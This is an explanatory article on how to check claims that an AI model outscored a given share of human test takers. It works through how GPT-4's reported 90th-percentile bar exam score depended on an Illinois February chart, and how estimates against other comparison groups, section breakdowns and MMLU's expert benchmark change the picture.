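# How to check a claim that an AI model beat a given share of human exam takers, and what past corrections teach forecasters

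## What an exam percentile means for a person and for a model

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next). The company announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The figure appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with results on about thirty other tests written for people, and news outlets and legal scholars repeated it widely. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, later placed the same score between the 45th and the 68th percentile, depending on which human test takers it was compared with.

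Developers understandably report exam results as ranks, because few people outside the legal profession know whether 298 points out of 400 is good, while almost everyone thinks they know what it means to beat nine candidates in ten. Turning a set of answers into a rank takes several steps. These are routine for a human candidate, but for a model each step requires an assumption that nobody bothers to spell out for a person.

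### From answers to a rank

Marking produces a raw score, the number or share of points earned. On the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, the raw score is the number of correct answers out of 175, because only 175 of the 200 questions count. Raw scores are of little use beyond a single sitting, because some sittings have harder questions than others. Reshetar (2023), who directs assessment and research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, explains that exam makers correct for this with a statistical adjustment called equating. The result is a scaled score, which people can compare across sittings. Equally able candidates should get the same scaled score even if one faced harder questions and answered fewer correctly. Scaled scores on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam run from about 40 to 200.

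A score's percentile is the share of people in a stated comparison group who scored lower. It depends on who is in that group as much as on how the candidate did.

A percentile is incomplete unless the comparison group is named. In an invented example, ten people sit an exam with a pass mark of 266, and their scaled scores are 240, 252, 258, 265, 271, 276, 282, 288, 295 and 305. Another candidate scores 285. Seven of the ten scored lower, so 285 is at the 70th percentile of everyone who sat the exam. Six of the ten passed, and three of those six scored lower, so 285 is at the 50th percentile of those who passed. Both figures are correct. In general, if a share *f* of the group failed and a passing score is at *p* among everyone, it is at (*p* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) among those who passed, which here is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

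As Martínez points out, NCBE does not publish percentiles for the bar exam, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from other data.

### Why some percentiles are ranges

Many exams report only a few possible marks, so many people tie. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US secondary-school students take to try to earn university credit, have marks from 1 to 5. In the score distribution that OpenAI used for AP Art History, 14% of students had a 5. A student with a 5 beat the 86% with lower marks and tied with the rest, so the mark corresponds to a range from the 86th percentile to the 100th. OpenAI gave both ends of such ranges in its table of results but plotted only the lower end in its chart. GPT-4's 5 on AP Biology, the highest possible mark, therefore appears in the chart as the 85th percentile.

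A score that covers a wide range of percentiles can hide differences between models. GPT-4 and the earlier model GPT-3.5 both got a 2 on AP English Language, a score that runs from the 14th percentile to the 44th, so one may have written much better essays than the other.

The percentile range for a given score also changes from year to year. According to the College Board's *Past AP United States Government and Politics Score Distributions*, 12.0% of students earned a 5 in that subject in 2022, which matches the 88th to 100th percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. In 2026 the share was 23%, so a 5 would now mean the 77th to 100th. Most of the change came between 2023 and 2024, when the share rose from 12.8% to 24.3%. The College Board, which runs the exams, has applied a new method of setting score standards to a range of subjects, and a jump that large looks more like a change in the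 score boundary than an improvement in the students. In AP Art History, by contrast, the College Board's *2026 AP Score Distributions* shows that 15% earned a 5 in 2026, almost the same share as in OpenAI's figures.

OpenAI's ranges for the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two American school mathematics competitions, reflect uncertainty about the comparison group as well as ties between candidates. The organisers had not yet published the 2022 score distributions, so OpenAI used two distributions from November 2021 and reported the lowest and highest percentiles they gave.

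### The Uniform Bar Exam

Each US state licenses its own lawyers, but most now use a common test, the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). It takes twelve hours over two days and has three parts.

| Part | Content | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 6 hours |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 6 essays | 120 | 3 hours |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical tasks | 80 | 3 hours |

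The practical tasks resemble a junior lawyer's work. Candidates receive a case file and a small library of legal materials, some of which may contradict real law, and write a document such as a memo using only these materials. States grade the essays and the practical tasks themselves. NCBE converts those marks to the scale of the multiple-choice part and calculates the total out of 400. Individual parts generally have no minimum score, so a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers.

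Each state also sets its own pass mark. In February 2023, the last sitting before GPT-4's release, pass marks ranged from 260 to 273, with Arizona's the highest. Arizona lowered its mark to 270 that July, and the marks on NCBE's current list range from 260 to 270.

A team from the legal software company Casetext, Stanford University's CodeX centre and other institutions, not OpenAI, ran the simulated exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of 297, one point below OpenAI's figure. Both totals are more than twenty points above the highest pass mark at the time. The claim that GPT-4 passed depends only on its score and the pass mark, so disputes over percentiles don't affect it. Checking the claim about the top 10% also requires other people's scores.

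There will soon be no new scores of that kind. Ten jurisdictions held the first sitting of a redesigned bar exam in July 2026 (NCBE, *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, 2026), and NCBE (2026) has scheduled the last sitting of the old exam for February 2028.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

The bar exam was one line in a long table. The selection below, from OpenAI's figures, runs from the best percentile to the worst.

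| Exam | Who takes it | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | applicants to graduate school | 169 / 170 | ~99th | ~63rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam | mostly law graduates | 298 / 400 | ~90th | ~10th |
| LSAT | applicants to law school | 163 / 180 | ~88th | ~40th |
| GRE Quantitative | applicants to graduate school | 163 / 170 | ~80th | ~25th |
| GRE Writing | applicants to graduate school | 4 / 6 | ~54th | ~54th |
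| AP Calculus BC | secondary-school students | 4 / 5 | 43rd–59th | 0th–7th |
| AP English Literature | secondary-school students | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 | school mathematics competitors | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces | competitive programmers | rating of 392 | below 5th | below 5th |

The percentile column is only partly a profile of GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses, because the comparison group changes from row to row. The AP percentiles rank GPT-4 against teenagers. The Codeforces percentile ranks it against people who enter that website's programming contests because they like them, so GPT-4 could place near the bottom and still program better than most people. The Codeforces figure also comes from simulated contests that OpenAI ran under its own rules.

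Martínez found the table of results suspicious. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the bar exam percentile rose by 80 points, more than on any other test. Half of the bar exam is written work, yet GPT-4's percentile was no better than its predecessor's on the exams that tested writing (GRE Writing and the two AP English exams). This pattern justifies a closer look, but it isn't evidence of an error. Scores on most exams cluster in the middle, so a candidate whose score moves through that range passes many people at once. An essay on the law of evidence also requires different skills from an essay on a novel.

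GPT-4's results on the two mathematics competitions were stranger. It placed between the 6th and 12th percentile on the AMC 10 but between the 45th and 66th on the AMC 12, which covers more advanced material. Some of the gap may be noise, since the percentiles are extrapolated and a version of GPT-4 without image input scored 36 points on the AMC 10 and 48 on the AMC 12, compared with 30 and 60 for the full version. Even so, a student who beat half the field on the AMC 12 would be unlikely to finish near the bottom on the AMC 10.

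### What the rank says about a person, and what it assumes about a model

Readers who see a human candidate's percentile already know a good deal about the candidate. According to Katz and colleagues, the typical person who sits the bar exam has at least seven years of higher education, including law school, and has usually paid for a preparation course. About one in five still fails at the first attempt. If a candidate scores at the 90th percentile of such a group, readers can reasonably conclude that she knows the tested law, and can apply it under time pressure, better than nine-tenths of people who prepared in much the same way. Most readers also suppose that she is good at related things the exam did not test. This is often a sensible guess about people, because they learned the tested and untested skills together.

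The ranking also depends on everyone having taken the same exam in the same way. Reshetar cites the testing profession's standards, under which directions, conditions and scoring must follow the same detailed procedures for all test takers. Otherwise, scores become less comparable. OpenAI aimed to simulate the conditions and scoring of the real exams, but even a careful simulation can differ from a real sitting in ways that affect the ranking.

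GPT-4's percentile means what it would for a person only if three conditions hold. First, the comparison group must be the one readers imagine. Someone who hears "top 10% on the bar exam" may well picture practising lawyers, but the calculation included people who failed. Second, GPT-4's total must come from a roughly human mix of abilities, because a high score on one part of the exam can make up for a low score on another. Third, the people who graded its written answers must have been about as strict as the states' own graders.

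The questions must also be new to the model. If its training data included test questions or answers, a problem called contamination, its score may measure memory of those questions. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the exam problems. The company scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result.

Martínez has a broader worry that the model is effectively taking a closed-book exam with the book open, because its parameters (the stored numbers that determine its output) hold so much text from training. The comparison is only partly fair, since human candidates also spend months memorizing rules and the exam is meant to reward them for it. A stronger objection is that people who can recite a rule have usually studied it in a way that also taught them to use it, and this has not yet been shown for models.

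A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to draw out its best performance. A bar candidate gets one attempt at each question and no help with how to read it. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 the parts of each essay question one at a time, after finding that it answered in more detail that way, and averaged its multiple-choice score over three runs. They also expected more elaborate prompting to raise the score, so a result can overstate how well a model would do under a candidate's conditions and still understate what it can do.

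Anyone checking a model's exam percentile has to find out which people the model was ranked against, how its score breaks down by section, and who graded the written answers and by what standard. They also have to find out whether the questions were in the training data, and what prompts, attempts and time the model had. Finally, they have to find out how far success on the exam carries over to the work the exam is meant to represent.

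## Finding who the model was compared with

GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam ranks it against people who took the exam in Illinois in February 2019. Most people who take it in February have already failed at least once. OpenAI's announcement referred only to "test takers" and gave no source for the figure, so readers could not have known either fact.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

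OpenAI says in an appendix to its report that its percentiles come from "official score distributions", except those for the two school mathematics competitions, and it cites five references. Two are about the SAT, a university admission test, and the others cover the AP exams, the GRE and a biology contest. Martínez went through them and found nothing about the bar exam. The only other detail in the appendix about that exam is that collaborators at Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre ran it.

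Those collaborators had written a draft paper that mainly compared GPT-4's score with the pass marks and the average candidate's score. The percentile appeared in a footnote, which Martínez quotes. The testers used a chart "from a recent exam administration" to place GPT-4's total near the 90th percentile. They placed ChatGPT's total below the 10th. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

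OpenAI's table lists GPT-4 at "~90th" and GPT-3.5 at "~10th". The company seems to have taken both figures from the footnote instead of looking the scores up, because "~10th" is too high for GPT-3.5's score of 213. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, even a score of 220 is only at the 5th percentile, and Martínez puts 213 at about the 2nd. The "~10th" is more likely a rounding of "below the 10th" than a reading from the chart.

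The footnote, as quoted, does not name the chart. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies it as the chart for Illinois's February 2019 exam, given four years before GPT-4 came out. On that chart, 290 points is the 85th percentile and 300 is the 90th, so 298 is about the 89th.

Illinois was unusual in publishing percentile charts for its own bar exam. Candidates elsewhere used them as a rough guide, and coaching companies encouraged this. JD Advising's *UBE Percentiles* page recommends an Illinois chart as the closest thing available and says the numbers "do not change drastically between administrations". Its worked example puts a score of 230 at the 9th percentile, which matches the February 2019 chart. On the July 2018 chart, 230 is at the 4th percentile. Anyone searching online for bar exam percentiles could easily have picked up February numbers without realizing that July had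 a separate chart.

The comparison group became even vaguer as the claim spread. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* at least attributed the figure to the testers. The university announcement of the work by Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the bar exam, against an average of 68%, and that this placed it in the 90th percentile. Those two percentages match the multiple-choice results, so the announcement attached a percentile for the whole exam to a score on half of it. A Forbes headline that Martínez cites described the people GPT-4 had beaten as "lawyers trying to pass the bar", though most of them were not yet lawyers.

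### Why February and July give different answers

States hold the bar exam twice a year. Most new law graduates take it in July, and those who fail can try again in February. In 2019, the multiple-choice half had 45,334 takers in July and 21,316 in February, according to *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)*, a statistics page in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner.

Illinois figures that Martínez collected show how different the two groups are. In February 2021, 426 of the state's 710 candidates (60%) were repeat takers. In February 2023, the pass rate was 62% among first-timers, 35% among repeaters and 43% overall, so about 70% of the candidates must have been repeaters. The July pass rate was 68%. On the charts, the median score was about 282 in July and about 264 in February.

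On the July 2018 chart, 290 points is at the 59th percentile and 300 is at the 70th, which puts GPT-4's 298 at the 68th. So the same score in the same state ranks about 21 percentile points lower when compared with people who took the exam seven months earlier.

Those sittings were typical. A multiple-choice score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd in February 2019, according to MBE Tutorial's *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a post on a bar exam tutor's blog. MBE Tutorial's *MBE Percentiles (July 2017)* (2017) puts the same score at the 69th percentile in February 2017 and the 47th that July. The July group was stronger both times, so a candidate near the middle ranked more than twenty percentile points lower in July with the same score.

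The fairest comparison group might be everyone who takes the exam in a year, including February takers. If the two Illinois percentiles are weighted by the national numbers of takers for 2019, GPT-4 is at about the 75th percentile. But this method double-counts anyone who fails in July and retakes the exam in February, and it counts them among the people the model beat.

### The estimate for first-time takers

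The July group also includes repeat takers, who make up about 23% of it nationally and score on average 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Martínez wanted to rank GPT-4 against first-timers alone, but no one publishes their score distribution, so he estimated it. He assumed their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He then needed only the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean.

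The mean was fairly easy to estimate. NCBE reports that first-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Converting essay marks to the multiple-choice scale gives both halves roughly the same mean, so he doubled that figure to get 287.6 out of 400.

For the standard deviation he worked backwards from a pass rate. On a bell curve, the share of people below a given score determines how many standard deviations that score is from the mean. This number is called *z*. If *x* is the pass mark and μ is the mean, the standard deviation σ is

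σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

He used New York, which has more candidates than any other jurisdiction and a pass mark of 266. His paper does not give the pass rate, but his results fit a σ of about 35.5, which would mean about 73% of first-timers passed. If 27% fall below the pass mark, *z* is about −0.61, so σ is (266 − 287.6) / −0.61, or about 35.4.

GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.29 standard deviations, above the mean. About 62% of a normal distribution is below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

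To compare GPT-4 with people who qualified as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Among first-timers, a score of 270 is at the 31st percentile and GPT-4's score is at the 62nd, so GPT-4's place among those who passed is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 0.45, or the 45th percentile.

| Comparison group | GPT-4 (298 points) | GPT-3.5 (213 points) |
|---|---|---|
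| Illinois takers, February 2019 | about 89th | about 2nd |
| Illinois takers, July 2018 | 68th | about 1st |
| First-time takers | 62nd | about 2nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 0th |

The improvement from one model to the next also shrinks, from 80 percentile points in OpenAI's table to about 60 when the models are compared with first-time test takers. Martínez still calls the improvement impressive, and the difference between the models' exam scores is unchanged.

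### The 45th percentile and the 48th

The paper gives two figures for the last group, those who passed. The abstract, introduction and discussion put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile, but the results section and the main table of estimates put it at the 45th. In the fuller table that converts scores to percentiles, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, which GPT-4 did not get.

The journal abstract's 48th percentile for those who passed is most likely left over from an earlier draft. In a footnote, Martínez mentions that a previous version estimated the standard deviation from the Illinois July chart. The abstract on SSRN, a website for working papers, still gives the 48th percentile among those who passed and the 63rd among first-timers. The journal abstract gives the 48th and the 62nd, apparently because only the first-timer figure was updated when the method changed. The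 two older figures are consistent with each other if the standard deviation is about 31. A score of 298 is then at the 63rd percentile among first-timers, and the pass mark is at the 29th. That puts 298 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, since (63 − 29) / (100 − 29) is 0.48.

The difference is small, and the published method gives the 45th percentile. That figure may be the less accurate of the two, however, because there are good reasons to think the method makes the spread of scores too wide.

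### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The estimate for first-timers depends little on the spread, because 298 is close to the mean, where wide and narrow curves give similar percentiles. If New York's pass rate had been 78%, σ would be 28 and GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile. With a pass rate of 70%, σ would be 41 and GPT-4 would be at the 60th. An error in the mean would matter more, since moving the mean by five points changes the percentile by about five.

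The two inputs also come from different populations, since the mean is national and the pass rate is New York's. This could make the estimate of σ too high or too low, but three details in the paper's tables suggest that 35.5 is too high.

For the separate halves of the exam, Martínez used the spread of multiple-choice scores among all July takers instead of New York's pass rate, and assumed that first-timers vary by the same amount. His table implies a standard deviation of about 17.7 for each half, and the 35.5 for the whole exam is twice that. Totals can vary that much only if every candidate is exactly as far above or below average on one half as on the other. Real candidates are less consistent, and a strong half often makes up for a weak one, so the true spread of totals is narrower.

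The lower end of the table has a similar problem. It puts 240 points at the 9th percentile of first-timers but the 8th percentile of all July takers, although a low score should rank lower among first-timers because they are the stronger group. At the upper end, 330 points is at the 96th percentile on the July chart but only the 88th in the estimates for first-timers, and that gap is too large to be explained by leaving out repeaters.

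This last claim can be checked without assuming a bell curve. Suppose 77% of July takers are first-timers and 23% are repeaters, as in the national figures. If 96% of all July takers scored below 330, at least (96 − 23) / 77, or 95%, of first-timers did too, even if every repeater did. The 88th percentile is therefore too low, at least if Illinois had the usual share of repeaters. GPT-4 scored nowhere near 330, so this error doesn't affect its ranking. But anyone who uses the table to rank a later, stronger model will understate its position.

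The same reasoning can be used to check the claim about GPT-4. On the July chart, 68% of candidates scored below 298. If every repeater was among them, the share of first-timers below 298 was (68 − 23) / 77, or 58%. If repeaters did exactly as well as first-timers, it was 68%. Repeaters do worse than first-timers, but some score above 298, so the true figure is between the two. Suppose repeaters' average total is 32 points lower than first-timers', which is twice the gap on the multiple-choice half, and their scores vary as much as in the published estimate. About 88% of repeaters then fall below 298, as do 62% of first-timers, which is the same figure Martínez reached using his own method.

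A narrower spread does change GPT-4's estimated percentile among those who passed. With σ between 31 and 33, it is the 47th or 48th, so the old number in the abstract may be closer to the truth than the new one in the table. The pass mark matters at least as much. With the published σ of 35.5, a pass mark of 260 would put GPT-4 at about the 51st percentile of those who passed, and Arizona's old mark of 273 would put it at about the 42nd. We can safely conclude only that GPT-4 scored about as well as the middle of the group that passed first time.

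That group also differs slightly from the legal profession because it leaves out lawyers who passed on a second or third attempt. If they mostly passed by small margins, adding them would raise GPT-4's percentile a little.

Illinois was due to adopt the UBE in July 2019, according to The Bar Examiner's *33 UBE Jurisdictions*, so the July 2018 and February 2019 charts both describe the state's previous exam, which was similar to the UBE but not identical. This weakens both the 68th and 90th percentile figures, though probably not seriously. The national figures for first-timers and repeaters imply an average July total of about 280, close to the Illinois median of 282.

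### The testers' reply

The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two members of the team that had tested GPT-4, responded within weeks of the first version of the re-estimate. They told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They argued that GPT-4's true score might be higher because they had discarded high marks for its essays. They had also used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, and anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less since, which would make a more recent group easier to beat. They agreed with Martínez that any conversion is difficult because score distributions aren't published.

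Neither reason addresses the main objection, which is about who sits the exam in February. Either could in principle make up for it, but only if the effect were very large. The 90th percentile on the July chart is 320 points, and it must be at least that high among first-timers. To close the gap, the testers' caution over the essays would have to have lowered GPT-4's score by at least 22 points, on a half of the exam worth 200, or the standard of July candidates would have to have fallen by the same amount. (Whether the testers graded strictly or leniently is a separate dispute.) The mean for first-timers comes from an NCBE article published in 2022, so it presumably reflects much of any harm from the pandemic, and GPT-4 is still only ten points above it.

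The testers' footnote accurately described what one chart showed for one sitting. The statement became misleading when OpenAI put it in the first paragraph of its announcement without mentioning the chart. Still, the testers could have said that the chart was for February, which would have explained most of the result to a reader who knows the bar exam.

Katz and Bommarito also told Reuters that they would correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. The main text of the version published in 2024 leads with the total of 297 and compares it with the pass marks. It gives no percentile for the total and mentions only in passing that GPT-4's percentile on the multiple-choice half was high. The paper's reference list includes the re-estimate. Martínez thanks Katz and Rosemary Reshetar of NCBE for comments.

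### Contests where the entrants have already been selected

The February chart made GPT-4 look better than it was because the comparison group was weaker than readers assumed. A strong comparison group has the opposite effect, as when GPT-4 ranked low among the competitive programmers on Codeforces.

OpenAI's table includes the 2020 semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150, which put it between the 99th and 100th percentiles. GPT-3.5 scored 43, between the 31st and 33rd. These percentiles come from the organisers' distribution of semifinal scores, which leaves out students who did not do well enough in an earlier round to qualify.

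The arithmetic is the same as for people who passed the bar exam, but in reverse. If a share *f* of the wider group failed to qualify, and a score beats a share *q* of those who qualified, then it beats about *f* + (1 − *f*)*q* of the wider group. This assumes that everyone who failed to qualify would have scored lower. Suppose, for illustration, that one entrant in ten reached the semifinal. GPT-3.5's score, at about the 32nd percentile of semifinalists, would then beat 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.32, or about 93%, of all entrants. Even this wider group includes only teenagers who chose to enter a biology contest.

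GPT-3.5's results in the biology semifinal (bottom third) and on the LSAT (40th percentile) don't show that it was worse at biology than at the reasoning the LSAT tests, because the two groups of test takers are too different. Since semifinalists are a selected group, GPT-4's place at the top of them is much more impressive than its place at the top of the February bar exam takers, although the two percentiles look alike in the same table.

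### The "expert" line on MMLU

Some comparisons with people show whether a model scored above or below a single human score, instead of giving a percentile. One of the best known uses MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

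*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test and estimated experts' score at about 89.8% without giving them the questions. Many of the questions come from real exams, and where data existed, the researchers used the accuracy of a test taker at the 95th percentile. That accuracy was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, which supplied the questions on professional medicine. Where they had no data, they made what they called an educated guess. The paper also reports that people without special training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. Guessing at random among four options gives 25%.

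The expert in this comparison is therefore a composite who does better than 95% of exam candidates in medicine, law, accounting and all the other subjects. No such person exists, and a real specialist who took the whole test would do well in a few subjects and struggle in many others. A model that falls just short of the expert score may know more across the 57 subjects than any human. But most people who sit licensing exams are at the start of their careers, so a model that beats the expert score has shown that it can outdo excellent candidates on exam questions, but not that it can outdo an experienced doctor. Because the expert score is partly guesswork, beating it by a point or two means very little.

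The choice of human benchmark can reverse the verdict. On the July bar exam chart, the 95th percentile is at about 328 points. If the testers had set expert level at that percentile, as MMLU's makers did, the same GPT-4 score would have fallen 30 points short. GPT-3.5's 70% on MMLU was twice the score of the untrained people and 20 points below the experts, so a developer could have truthfully described it as far better than humans or well short of them.

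### Matching the group to the question

The right comparison group depends on the question. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, considers first-time takers the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. In that case he would use people who passed. His reasoning is sensible, and it also applies to the other questions people have tried to answer with the same score.

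| Question | Comparison group | Answer for a score of 298 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score high enough for a licence? | none, only the pass mark | yes, in every UBE jurisdiction |
| How does it compare with people trying for the first time? | first-time takers | about the 62nd percentile |
| How does it compare with people who qualified? | first-time takers who passed | about the 45th to 48th percentile |
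| How does it compare with everyone at the main sitting? | all July takers | about the 68th percentile |
| How does it compare with a group made up mostly of repeat takers? | February takers | about the 89th percentile |

Hardly anyone who repeated the 90th percentile was asking the question in the last row.

Even a comparison with people who qualified may not show how well they could have done, and better data would not fix that. Bar candidates only need to pass, and a higher score gains them almost nothing. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares this to a military fitness test, where a recruit who has to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster, even if he could. Many of the people GPT-4 outscored may have stopped studying once they felt sure of passing. LSAT candidates, by contrast, have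 a reason to get every point they can, because law schools take high scores into account.

A forecaster should write down the question, including the people it is about, before looking for a score distribution. If the question is whether a model could replace a newly qualified lawyer, the comparison group has to be newly qualified lawyers, even if another group's scores are easier to find. Often no distribution exists for the right group. It is then better to report the score itself, with percentiles for one group known to be weaker and one known to be stronger, rather than a single percentile for whichever group has a chart online. For GPT-4, those two groups could have been the July takers and the first-timers who passed, and the claim would have read "298 out of 400, between the 45th and 68th percentile".

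## Splitting the overall score into its parts

GPT-4's 298 points on the bar exam consisted of 158 for multiple choice and 140 for written work, each out of 200. A candidate with 149 on each half would have the same total, as would one with 190 and 108. Because the exam adds the two scores, the total doesn't show whether a strong half has made up for a weak one.

GPT-4 scored 158 points on multiple choice, so it needed only 115 from the written work to pass in Arizona, which then had the highest pass mark of any state using the exam. Martínez puts 115 at the 5th percentile of first-time takers. GPT-4 could therefore have passed in every state that used the exam while scoring lower on the written work than about 95% of first-time takers.

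### How GPT-4 did on each half

Martínez estimated percentiles for the two halves as well as for the total.

| Comparison group | Multiple choice (158) | Written work (140) | Total (298) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois takers, February 2019 | about 95th | about 69th | about 89th |
| Illinois takers, July 2018 | 86th | 48th | 68th |
| First-time takers | 79th | 42nd | 62nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 69th | 15th | 45th |

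GPT-4 came close to the headline claim on multiple choice, even against July takers. Its written score fell well short in both groups, slightly below the middle of the July group and only at the 69th percentile of the weaker February group. All the written percentiles depend on the testers' own essay marks being accurate.

The 15th percentile in the bottom row is probably too low. To estimate it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, because 135 is half the usual pass mark of 270. But people can pass with less than 135 on one half if they do well enough on the other. He acknowledges that assuming they can't is implausible, and expects the assumption to lower the percentile for one half about as much as it raises it for the other.

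A rough calculation suggests that both percentiles are too low. Mark Albanese reported in The Bar Examiner in 2016 that scores on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.66 in July 2015 (1 would mean that one score perfectly predicted the other). The calculation assumes that first-timers' scores follow bell curves with that correlation, and with the mean and spread that Martínez used for each half. It puts GPT-4's written score at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, which is still poor, and its multiple-choice score at about the 70th.

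The 18-point gap between the halves is less unusual than the percentiles suggest. If the standard deviation is 17.7 points on each half and the correlation between them is 0.66, the difference between a candidate's two scores has a standard deviation of 17.7 × √(2 × (1 − 0.66)), or 14.6 points. About 11% of human candidates, or about 5,000 people in a sitting the size of July 2019's, would then score at least 18 points higher on multiple choice than on written work.

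### How GPT-4 did in each subject

The multiple-choice half has nearly equal numbers of questions on each of seven subjects. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy in each subject with the average for students on NCBE's online study platform. Four of the subjects also came up in the essays, which the testers marked out of 6.

| Subject | GPT-4 | Student average | Difference (points) | GPT-4's essay mark |
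|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 85.2% | 65% | +20.2 | 5.0 |
| Contracts | 88.1% | 70% | +18.1 | 4.2 |
| Real property | 79.7% | 65% | +14.7 | 4.2 |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 71% | +10.1 | no essay |
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 59% | +2.1 | 3.5 |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 72% | −2.6 | no essay |
| Torts | 64.9% | 71% | −6.1 | no essay |
| All subjects | 75.7% | 68% | +7.7 | 4.2 (six essays) |

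GPT-4 beat the average student in five of the seven subjects. Each subject has about 28 questions, so one question is worth about 3.5 percentage points, which is more than GPT-4's lead in civil procedure or its deficit in constitutional law. A different set of 28 questions could easily have moved any of these scores by nine points, and averaging several runs on the same questions doesn't remove this source of error. Only the leads in evidence and contracts are clearly too large to be luck.

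The torts result is more worrying than a six-point deficit suggests. The testers asked GPT-4 to rank its three best answers out of four. In torts, it left out the correct answer about 15% of the time, effectively ranking it last. This almost never happened in contracts.

GPT-4's essay results broadly match its multiple-choice results, though one essay per subject is weak evidence. Its best essay was on the law of evidence and its worst was on civil procedure, which scored below the 4 that states generally treat as a pass. The testers had expected the practical tasks, which involve partly invented law, to be harder than the essays, but GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both.

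### Why its other writing results raised doubts

OpenAI published only the total score for the bar exam, but readers could have suspected from its other results that the model was weak on the written half. The clearest sign was the GRE, where the model scored at about the 99th percentile on the multiple-choice verbal questions but about the 54th on the essays. Those percentiles are comparable because the same people take both sections. The model did even worse on AP English Literature, which also depends partly on essays.

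If GPT-4 wrote about as well as the average bar candidate, it would have struggled to reach the 90th percentile, which is 320 points on the July chart. An average written score of about 141 leaves 179 to come from multiple choice, and Martínez puts 180 at the 98th percentile of first-time takers. A reader who trusted the headline claim therefore had to believe that GPT-4 outscored nearly all first-time takers on multiple choice, or that it wrote much better about law than about literature.

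The doubt was justified because GPT-4's written score was ordinary, but no one could have learned from the writing results that the error came from the February chart.

Models of that period did not always do better on multiple choice than on essays. GPT-4 got the top mark in AP US History, which includes essays, although good multiple-choice answers may have made up for weak essays there too. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes a test in which the earlier ChatGPT took exams in four courses at the University of Minnesota Law School, averaged a C+, and did better on the essays than on multiple choice. Anyone checking a claim therefore needs the scores for each part of the exam in question.

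### Whether newer models still write worse than they choose

Barros, Moore and Barros-King, in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, tested several OpenAI models on multiple-choice and essay questions from a first-year property course at Stetson University. GPT-4 answered 54 of the 98 multiple-choice questions correctly, GPT-4o answered 62, and GPT-5, tested in August 2025, answered 92. The essay questions describe a situation and ask the student to discuss the legal issues it raises. GPT-4 missed the central issue in all three examples the paper gives, and each answer would have failed. GPT-5 found the issue every time. But when the researchers gave it one of the questions again, it incorrectly stated that a woman who had sold one of her two lots no longer owned any land there.

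GPT-4 scored 55% on these multiple-choice questions, far below its 80% on the bar exam's property questions. The course questions may have been harder. Barros and colleagues argue that the bar exam also gives candidates more help, because its essay questions list the issues to discuss and its multiple-choice options include legal reasons. A model can therefore earn a respectable mark on the bar essays despite being weak at spotting issues, just as it can earn a respectable total despite weak essays.

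Law school grades give a rough comparison with people, because professors grade on a curve. At the University of Maryland, professors found that GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between D and B+. Three semesters later, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), OpenAI's o3 took eight finals and got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. The professors had good explanations for its two weakest results. In one course, the Supreme Court had overturned a key precedent too recently for o3 to know, and in the other, they had forgotten to give it part of the instructions.

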